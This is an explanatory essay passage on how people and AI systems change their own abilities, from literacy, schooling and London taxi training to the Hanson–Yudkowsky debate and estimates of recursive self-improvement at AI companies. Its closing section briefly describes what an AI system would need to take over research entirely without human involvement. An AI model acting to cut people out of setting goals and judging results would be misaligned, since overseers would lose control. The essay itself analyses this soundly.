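However, the models in which schooling raised *g* also fitted the data well. The participants took the later tests more than half a century after leaving school, so an early rise in *g* could have faded. They had also taken only one test in childhood, which makes it hard to measure how much their general ability had changed. Most studies in the 2018 meta-analysis looked at single tests, so it couldn't determine whether schooling raises *g*, but it found gains in reasoning and memory as well as vocabulary. The German school trial described earlier also found that working-memory training helped children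 in other areas a year later.

*Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* (2020) suggests that schooling could improve reasoning by teaching better strategies, or by demanding more mental effort than the alternatives. It also discusses two views of *g*, or general cognitive ability. If *g* is a single capacity, such as the efficiency of the brain, then teaching someone vocabulary shouldn't change it. On a rival view, called mutualism, abilities are correlated because each helps the others develop. For example, a child who reads well understands more of her mathematics textbook. If mutualism is right, improving particular skills also improves general ability.

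### What learning to read changes

Researchers can study one way schooling affects the brain by comparing adults who can read with adults who never had the chance to learn. Dehaene, Pegado and colleagues (2010), in *How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language*, scanned the brains of 10 adults who couldn't read, 22 who had learned as adults and 31 who had learned as children. In readers, written words produced a stronger response in the visual word form area, a patch on the underside of the left hemisphere. Readers also had stronger responses to pictures across much of the visual system, including the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. Speech produced more activity in readers in a region that handles the sounds of words. Most of these differences were present even in people who had learned to read as adults.

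Writing is too recent for a reading area to have evolved, so these brain regions must once have done something else. Dehaene and colleagues found a small loss of responses to faces in the word area, which suggested that reading takes over space from older functions. Hervais-Adelman, Kumar and colleagues tested this idea in a larger study in India of people ranging from completely illiterate to highly literate, published as *Learning to read recycles visual cortical networks without destruction* (2019). According to the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Learning to read boosts the visual brain*, the areas for faces, houses and tools were no smaller in readers and had not moved. The word area overlapped these areas and still responded to other kinds of picture.

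People who learn to read may differ from those who don't in wealth or health, so it helps to follow the same people over time. In *Reading instruction causes changes in category-selective visual cortex*, researchers randomly assigned five-year-olds to lessons in either reading or spoken language. The two kinds of lesson changed the children's visual responses differently, but without a clear trade-off between responses to words and to other pictures. Skeide, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to read alters cortico-subcortical cross-talk in the visual system of illiterates*, found that six months of literacy lessons changed how adults' visual cortex interacted with deeper parts of the brain. Learning to read therefore changes the visual system, probably without doing much harm to face recognition.

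In 2009 Manuel Carreiras and colleagues also found differences in brain structure among former guerrilla fighters in Colombia. Those who had learned to read as adults had more gray matter in several regions than those who hadn't. More gray matter need not mean more neurons, since extra branches and connections could also thicken the tissue. *Why did humans surpass all other primates?* describes a count of neurons in part of the hippocampus in men's donated brains. The counts did not differ between men with at most four years of schooling and men with at least eight.

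Learning to read changes how people perceive mirror images. People who haven't learned to read tend to treat them as equivalent, just as a cup is the same cup when it faces the other way. Readers have to overcome this habit because it makes *b* hard to tell from *d*. But the editorial *The impact of learning to read on visual processing* describes a large study of children in which learning to read had no visible effect on general tests of visual skill, and suggests that literacy may alter only the aspects of vision that get in the way of reading.

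These findings support Heyes's account of reading and show that literacy affects even the first visual area of the cortex. However, the studies measured responses to words and pictures, not whether readers had become better at learning unrelated things.

### London taxi trainees

To get a license, a London taxi driver has to learn about 25,000 streets and thousands of places of interest, which usually takes three or four years. For *Acquiring “the Knowledge” of London's Layout Drives Structural Brain Changes* (2011), Woollett and Maguire scanned 79 men starting this training and 31 men who were not training. Three to four years later, they rescanned 39 trainees who had qualified, 20 who had not, and all the controls.

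The groups were alike at the start in memory, IQ and brain structure. By the end, every man who qualified had gained gray matter in the back part of the hippocampus, a region important for memory and navigation. The other groups showed no significant change. Trainees who qualified had studied for about 35 hours a week, compared with 17 for those who failed. Their total over the whole period was nearly 6,000 hours, hundreds of times as much as most brain-training trials required.

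Drivers also seem to have become worse at learning some kinds of new material. After half an hour, the newly qualified drivers remembered a complicated drawing less well than the controls did. In an earlier comparison by the same researchers, *Navigational expertise may compromise anterograde associative memory* (2009), established drivers also remembered fewer new pairs of words. *The effect of navigational expertise on wayfinding in new environments* reports that drivers had taken longer to learn where 16 objects belonged on a table. If the training had improved memory in general, drivers should have done better on these tasks.

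The trainees who qualified weren't randomly selected, and Woollett and Maguire suggest that they may have had brains that change more readily. Men who failed were also better than the controls at judging distances between London landmarks, although their scans showed no change. So a person can learn a good deal about a city without visible growth in the hippocampus.

### The rise and fall of test scores

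Over the twentieth century, people in many countries scored increasingly higher on the same intelligence tests. *Inequality, Education, Workforce Preparedness, and Complex Problem Solving* reports a rise of about three IQ points per decade. This rise is called the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, the political scientist who documented it in the 1980s. Genes can't change enough in a few generations to explain a rise this fast, so most researchers look for environmental causes.

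Longer schooling is one explanation. If a country's average schooling rose by five years over a century and each year added two points, that would explain 10 of the 30 points. Better nutrition, less childhood disease and smaller families may explain some of the rest. Flynn stressed changes in habits of thought. Asked what a dog and a rabbit have in common, someone a century ago might have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits, whereas people today say that both are mammals. Test designers reward the second answer, though the first shows no lack of intelligence. In line with this, Jan te Nijenhuis and Henk van der Flier found in a 2013 meta-analysis, cited by Ritchie and colleagues, that scores rose most on the tests least closely related to *g*.

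The rise has since stopped or reversed in several countries. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg reported in 2018 that the scores of Norwegian conscripts rose until the cohorts born in the mid-1970s and then fell. They also compared brothers born years apart and found that the younger ones scored lower, much as in the population as a whole. A change in which families had children would not produce a trend between brothers, so the cause must be something that changed within families' lifetimes, rather than immigration or larger families among less intelligent parents, as some people had suggested.

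Nobody has established the cause. Candidates include changes in how schools teach, less reading and more time on screens, and tests that no longer match the skills people practice. Results from the United States partly fit the last explanation. Elizabeth Dworak and colleagues reported in 2023 that American adults' scores on several reasoning tests fell between 2006 and 2018, while their scores for mentally rotating objects rose.

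### Taking the chatbot away

Chatbots arrived too late to have caused a decline that began in the 1990s, but they can now do much of the work that students once had to do themselves. Researchers have tested the effect of this help by letting people practice with a chatbot and then taking it away.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. Some practiced mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints rather than answers, and some without AI. According to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*, students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48 percent more practice problems than those without AI, but then scored 17 percent lower on a test taken without AI. The hint-giving version raised practice scores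 by 127 percent, but its users did about as well on the test as students who had practiced without AI, so it avoided the harm without measurably improving what students could do by themselves. Students who used AI also overestimated how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomized experiments with 1,222 American adults. In two of them, people worked on fractions, with or without a chatbot that already had the solutions. In the other, they answered reading questions. After about ten minutes, the chatbot disappeared without warning and everyone faced three more problems. These were the results on those problems:

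| Experiment | Solved after using AI | Solved without ever having AI | Skipped after using AI | Skipped without ever having AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerated the difference because the researchers excluded people who solved too few early problems, and the chatbot helped weak performers in the AI group avoid exclusion. When the improved design excluded people based on a test taken beforehand, the gap shrank to six percentage points, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance. Participants lost no pay by giving up, since their pay didn't depend on correct answers.

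How people used the chatbot seems to matter. In the improved experiment, those who said they mainly asked for answers later solved 65 percent of the problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as people who had never had AI. But participants chose how to use the chatbot, so the two groups may have differed in motivation. The experiments also can't show whether the harm lasts beyond the session. Some of the harm is probably just missed practice, since the control group had worked through about a dozen fraction problems unaided.

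A much larger study, *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026), suggests that something similar is happening outside experiments. It analyzed ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics program. Students can paste a word problem into a chatbot more easily than a problem that requires them to manipulate a graph on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, college students' time on word problems fell by 27 percent relative to graph problems. High school students' time fell by 31 percent, while ten-year-olds' hardly changed. On placement tests, students also got faster at word problems when unsupervised, but not when supervised. If they had become more efficient, they should have been faster in both settings.

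On supervised tests, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25 percent relative to graph problems. A student who would once have had a 60 percent chance of answering correctly would now have about a 53 percent chance. This estimate is based on only 6,698 answers, and the true fall could be anywhere from 2 to 44 percent. The researchers also couldn't see which students had used AI. As of June 2026, the paper had not been peer reviewed, according to FutureEd's *From the Field*. Still, the odds of a correct answer on unsupervised tests rose by 85 percent, and it is hard to think of a change in teaching that would lower one result and raise the other.

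On the extended-mind view, the student and the chatbot together have still improved. That may be enough for a student who will always have the chatbot and can tell when it is wrong, but one who never learns the method may be unable to check the answer. Learning to read, by contrast, alters the reader's visual system, and the change remains when she isn't reading.

### How deliberate these changes were

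A person can change herself on purpose without understanding the mechanism. Teachers taught children to read for thousands of years before anyone could scan a brain, and London's taxi licensing office wanted drivers to know the streets and wasn't trying to enlarge the hippocampus. Someone who lifts weights to get stronger is deliberately building muscle, even if she knows nothing about muscle cells. In the same sense, an adult who joins a literacy class is deliberately giving herself a new mental ability.

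Most schooling is harder to call self-modification, because the learner is a child and adults decide what she practices. As in embryo selection, one generation shapes the next, although a child has to do the learning herself and can resist it. The Norwegian government chose to keep children in school longer, and economists only later worked out how this had affected their test scores.

Deliberate control also requires noticing when a change goes wrong and correcting it. Young Norwegians' reasoning scores had been falling for years before researchers could rule out family composition as the cause, and researchers still can't say which change in the environment to reverse. A society in this position has a large influence on how minds develop but little control over it.

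## Evidence from the history of life, economic growth and AI development

In a 2008 argument about the whole history of life, Yudkowsky wrote that when something such as sex or science changes the optimizing process itself, "everything proceeds faster from there". If he was right, the largest accelerations on record should have followed such changes, and Hanson checked whether they had.

### Hanson's test

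In *Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism*, a June 2008 blog post, Hanson took Yudkowsky to be ranking innovations by how deeply they change the optimization process. In this ranking, the largest accelerations should come when a new optimizer takes over, as natural selection and later human culture did. Improvements to how that optimizer works, such as cells, sex, writing and science, should produce smaller accelerations, and ordinary inventions and adaptations the smallest.

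He first compared this ranking with five events that stand out in the fossil record:

| Event | Billions of years ago |
|---|---|
| First cells | 3.8 |
| Bacteria that grow in threads | 3.5 |
| Single cells with a nucleus | 1.8 |
| Sexual reproduction in such cells | 1.1 |
| Many-celled animals | 0.6 |

At most two of the five, cells and sex, changed how evolution works. None introduced a new optimizer, and Hanson thought the beginning of human culture was barely noticeable compared with them. He admitted that the fossil record is poor and concluded only that it doesn't strongly support the ranking.

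Readers of the post thought he had underrated humans. One pointed out that North America's large mammals disappeared at about the time people arrived. Another noted that pottery and particle accelerators appear only after human culture does. Both points fairly show that humans left conspicuous traces, but such traces don't measure a growth rate. The test is also weak because natural selection probably began before there were cells to leave fossils, so its arrival could not have shown up as an acceleration, however large it was.

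Hanson thought economic history allowed a clearer test. In an article for *IEEE Spectrum* that month, he had estimated that the number of hunter-gatherers doubled about every 250,000 years, the farming economy about every 900 years and the industrial economy about every 15 years. Growth therefore became nearly 300 times faster with farming, then another 60 times faster with industry. He estimated that the speedup when humans arrived was in the same range, whereas Yudkowsky's ranking seems to imply that it should be by far the largest.

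The causes of farming and industry didn't seem to fit either. Writing appeared around the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little for farmers. Hanson thought people began to farm once they had gradually learned enough about plants and animals to live in one place. He also doubted that scientific thinking caused industry, because it had appeared in many times and places without much effect. He guessed that industry needed networks of specialists, which could form only when the economy was large and dense enough.

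That guess may support Yudkowsky's argument more than Hanson intended. A network of specialists who build on one another's results changes how a society makes discoveries, even though each member's brain works as before. On that reading, industry followed a change in the search method, though a different one from the change Yudkowsky had named.

Hanson's last objection was that a future system able to alter every part of itself may still lack the wisdom to make useful alterations, so gaining that ability need not cause a dramatic acceleration. Results from the self-modifying program STOP support this objection, since the program got worse as it rewrote itself with weaker language models.

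### Yudkowsky's replies

Yudkowsky answered in November 2008, in two posts reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). In the first, "Observing Optimization", he objected to measuring progress by population or output. A new kind of wolf that uses 10 percent more energy and hunts 20 percent better may replace the old kind, but if prey is limited, there will then be fewer wolves. Complexity is no easier to measure. A liver fluke takes several forms as it passes through water, a snail, a blade of grass and a sheep, and nobody can say whether that makes it more advanced than a frog.

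This objection has some merit when applied to Hanson's growth figures. He used the size of animal brains for the time before humans, and population and production for later periods, so the jump at the arrival of humans is between two different kinds of measure.

Yudkowsky preferred to measure how long a new adaptation takes to replace an old one after conditions change. He expected sex to shorten that time and to let a species maintain more genetic information despite harmful mutations. He also said that deriving a prediction about fossils from this was difficult and controversial. Laboratory experiments are a better test. In Cooper's *E. coli*, recombination helped useful mutations take over sooner, as Yudkowsky predicted.

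His second post, "Life's Story Continues", argued that an innovation's impact depends on more than how deeply it changes the process of evolution. Multicellular animals, for example, opened up a vast range of new body plans without changing how evolution searches. He also explained that changes to the process are rare because one that speeds up evolution will die out unless it also helps its carriers within the next generation or two.

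In the same post, Yudkowsky had difficulty applying his own categories. He called it a matter of taste whether cells had changed the process, and when he came to DNA, he joked that his abstractions were breaking down. This ambiguity makes his theory hard to refute, because a defender can decide which level an innovation belongs to after seeing how much difference it made.

Hanson asked why anyone should expect a future change to the optimization process to cause an acceleration if past accelerations need not have come from such changes. Yudkowsky replied that past optimization had involved almost no recursion, and that adding it would make a large difference. His argument rests on mechanism, and the historical record can do little to confirm it. Hanson eventually accepted that changes to the process may have larger effects on average than other innovations, but he wanted to count other factors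 too, such as how much an innovation makes possible. The record seems compatible with that conclusion, and neither man had a measure precise enough to support a stronger one.

### Learning that outlives the learner

The AI researcher Quintin Pope explains the speed of human progress differently. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, he argues that evolution wasted nearly everything animals learned until humans began to pass on knowledge through culture.

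Pope illustrates the difference with a rough calculation. If a brain adjusts itself twice a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in the time evolution makes one. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn survived into the next generation, culture would still accumulate information about 100,000 times as fast as genes do. On this account, the sudden acceleration came from passing learning on instead of losing it each generation, and brains themselves could have kept improving smoothly.

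He disputes the claim that AI systems will suddenly leap ahead of their training as humans leapt ahead of evolution. He argues that AI developers don't waste computing power the way evolution wasted lifetimes, so there is no similar reserve to release. Each new model starts training from scratch, but it also uses far more computing power than the one before, so reusing the old training would help much less than culture helped humans.

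One objection is that the calculation treats an adjustment in one brain as comparable to a generation of selection across a whole population, and nobody has a common unit for the two. Many animals also learn throughout their lives, and chimpanzees copy some skills from each other, yet none have developed anything like human technology. Brains probably had to change before culture could accumulate, so those changes deserve some of the credit Yudkowsky gave them.

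Another reply to the comparison with AI is that an agent whose weights stay fixed loses most of what it learns on a job unless it writes something down, much as an animal's learning dies with it. If developers found a good way to combine the experience of thousands of agents, they might gain a store of unshared learning of the kind Pope thinks AI lacks. His answer about training costs doesn't cover that case. Pope accepts that AI progress could become very fast, either because AI systems do AI research or because they seek out new data to learn from, but he denies that human evolution is evidence for this.

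Pope's argument also bears on Yudkowsky's claim about humans. If Pope is right, people sped up the larger process enormously without changing the brain's learning rules.

### When improvements feed on themselves

Whether such feedback fades or builds up depends on how each gain compares with the one before. Suppose a company improves its software in rounds, with the same staff and the same chips each time. The first round gains one unit, and every later round gains r times as much as the round before it. The total after n rounds is

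1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹

This total cannot exceed 1 ÷ (1 − r) if r is below 1, but it grows without limit if r is 1 or more.

| r | Total after 5 rounds | Total after 20 rounds | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 4.1 | 8.8 | 10 |
| 1.0 | 5.0 | 20.0 | none |
| 1.1 | 6.1 | 57.3 | none |

After five rounds, a process with r at 0.9 looks much like one at 1.1, even though only the first is heading for a ceiling. A few good years therefore can't show whether r is above or below 1. If r is below 1, running the rounds faster doesn't raise the ceiling, and the company only reaches it sooner.

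Each improvement may help people find the next one, which raises r, but the easiest improvements are usually found first, which lowers it. The value of r can also change over time. Hyperagents, for instance, made good progress at first but leveled off within a few hundred rounds, so their r must have fallen below 1.

As a human example, Hanson cited Engelbart's team, which planned to use its own computer tools to build better ones. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson saw no sign that its tools had made it radically more productive, even at improving those tools. He thought that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community rather than one team. Yudkowsky attributed the failure mainly to weak recursion,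 meaning that the team's output did too little to change the team itself. Both explanations could be true, and both imply that r was too low, but because the team lost funding, nobody saw how far it could have gone.

### AI systems that help to build their successors

In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported a small but complete loop of this kind, in which its Gemini models helped speed up the training of their successors. The company's coding agent AlphaEvolve uses Gemini models to propose changes to programs, and automatic tests decide which changes to keep. AlphaEvolve made one important operation in Gemini's training 23 percent faster, which cut the total training time by 1 percent.

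Suppose Google spent the whole saving on more searching, and that 1 percent more searching finds 1 percent more savings. If new savings were as easy to find as the old ones, the next round would save 1.01 percent, and r would be 1.01. If the best remaining change were only half as good, the next round would save about half a percent, and r would be about 0.5. So r depends almost entirely on how much is left to find, rather than on the direct boost from the first saving, and we can't infer how much is left from a single reported saving.

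Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the company rated its work from level 0, with no AI involved, to level 5, with no human involved. At level 3, AI does large chunks of a task under close direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 percent of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

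The company based these ratings on internal records such as Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Its own models did the rating, so nobody outside the company has checked whether the thresholds between levels are in the right place. The sharp rise may partly reflect where the threshold for level 4 falls. If many tasks were already close to it in February, a modest improvement in Claude could have moved a large number of them up to level 4.

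The same month, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. Its target date for an automated AI researcher is March 2028. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that OpenAI's headline figure measures how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

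A chart from OpenAI's report, reproduced by Willison (2026), shows that the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. Most of the rise came in the last few weeks, and Willison guesses that researchers had just gained access to a much better model.

### Which figures bear on r

All of these figures measure the share of work that AI does, which could be high whether r was 0.2 or 2. If Claude wrote all of Anthropic's code but people still took just as long to check it, progress might hardly speed up. Something like this has begun to happen. Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic adds to its products and systems, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck.

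A bottleneck limits how much a project gains from speeding up its other parts. If a project takes 50 hours of writing code and 50 hours of checking it, making the writing ten times faster cuts the total from 100 hours to 55. Even if the writing took no time, the checking would still take 50 hours, so faster writing alone could at most double the project's speed.

To estimate r, we would need to know how much AI speeds up research and how this changes from one model to the next. Anthropic gave a partial answer in its August 2026 risk report, which said, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), that AI makes the company's research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast. That is much less than the eightfold rise since 2024 that the company reports in the lines of code each engineer adds per day, but many of those lines may do little for research.

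Staff surveys are also hard to trust. In a 2025 randomized trial by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster. Later tools are much better, but people may be no better at judging their own speed. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside assessment of an earlier Anthropic report, raised the same concern about the surveys in that report. It added that AI could substantially speed up research before automating all of it.

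Steady progress at AI companies isn't evidence of strong feedback, because the companies keep adding people and chips. Each year, leading AI companies have been doubling or tripling their staff, and the world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold. Even if each improvement is harder to find than the last, a company can still progress at a constant rate by spending more on each one.

### An estimate of the feedback

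*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful attempt so far to measure the strength of the loop. In the paper's model, people and AI systems together improve algorithmic efficiency, so that training a model to a given standard takes less computing power. Better algorithms produce more capable models, which help with the next improvements. The paper measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

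They asked when progress would speed up with no increase in people or chips. The condition is that the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

return on research × research gain per index point × index points per unit of efficiency > 1

The first is about 1, since algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The last is about 6.5, counting each 2.7-fold increase in efficiency as one unit. The research gain per index point must therefore be more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 percent, because each additional point takes roughly 15 percent more efficiency to achieve and must make research at least that much more productive.

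Cunningham and colleagues then estimated the actual productivity gain per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude had made them four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, so the product of the three quantities is a little under 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues think the survey answers were very likely too high. If research were only twice as fast, the gain would be about 4 percent per point.

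These numbers suggest that the loop was too weak to sustain an acceleration over that period, but they are averages, and the loop may have strengthened recently. If research became twice as fast and the whole gain came over the last four of the 16 points, each of those points would have made research about 19 percent faster, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe that the gain per point has been rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

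Their threshold also differs from r = 1. If efficiency goes from 1 to 4, 9 and 16 over equal periods, each gain is larger than the last (3, then 5, then 7), so r is above 1 and there is no ceiling. But percentage growth falls from 300% to 125% and then 78%, so the process is below their threshold. An AI company below the threshold could keep improving indefinitely, but at a declining percentage rate.

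Several of the inputs are uncertain. The figure of 6.5 assumes that a better algorithm helps as much as a proportional increase in computing power, whatever the size of the model. Gundlach and colleagues found evidence that many algorithmic improvements help mainly in very large training runs. If so, a company that stopped adding chips would eventually get little from better algorithms. Research may also need more computing power for experiments, or more high-quality data, than the companies can get.

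AI systems may also be finding mainly the easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) models this idea by comparing an agent that optimizes an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples and takes the low-hanging fruit. METR looked for evidence in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and METR estimated that people now needed about 16 hours of work for each further 1 percent improvement. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on an already highly optimized version. They contributed little, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The test was hard because the easy gains were already gone, but a company whose AI systems could make only easy gains would soon run out of them too.

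Some evidence suggests that AI is getting better at choosing what to try, which is close to the wisdom that Hanson thought self-modifying systems might lack. Anthropic compared its researchers' decisions about AI research with its models' decisions. The model's choice was better 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025. These are the company's own comparisons, and a good choice at one step doesn't guarantee a good research program. In a July 2026 note, two of the economists who made the estimate called it "very loose". They wrote in METR (2026) that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration, because they found none of the evidence for a bottleneck overwhelming.

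Another possibility is that the loop speeds up only some abilities. Computers can quickly check whether a program runs faster, so AI may improve rapidly at that kind of work, and those gains may feed back into further improvements. AI could therefore keep getting better at improving AI training while progress stayed slow on problems where success is much harder to measure, such as running a hospital well.

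### What is improving itself

In these companies, staff and agents change the training code and data, and the newly trained model then helps them develop the next one, so no model rewrites itself alone. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes such a system of people, agents, automatic tests and computers as a form of recursive improvement if the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for the next.

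So the system that improves itself is the whole company, together with its suppliers of chips and electricity. Engelbart similarly treated trained people and their tools as one system to improve. The company can replace far more of its search method than a person can, since each new model may propose different changes and detect different mistakes. But its employees' brains still learn the same way as before, and each model's weights usually stay fixed while it works.

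People also still choose the goals and judge the results. To take over entirely, an AI system would have to notice a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use, all without human involvement. Anthropic says that Claude has not reached this level in any area of research the company measured.

People remain part of the system, so they can also decide to slow it down. On the weekend that OpenAI described how AI was speeding up its research, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for governments to impose safety rules, as Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. Local opposition also slows development, and led developers to cancel at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026. How strong the feedback is therefore depends partly on what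 people allow, which was never true of natural selection before humans.
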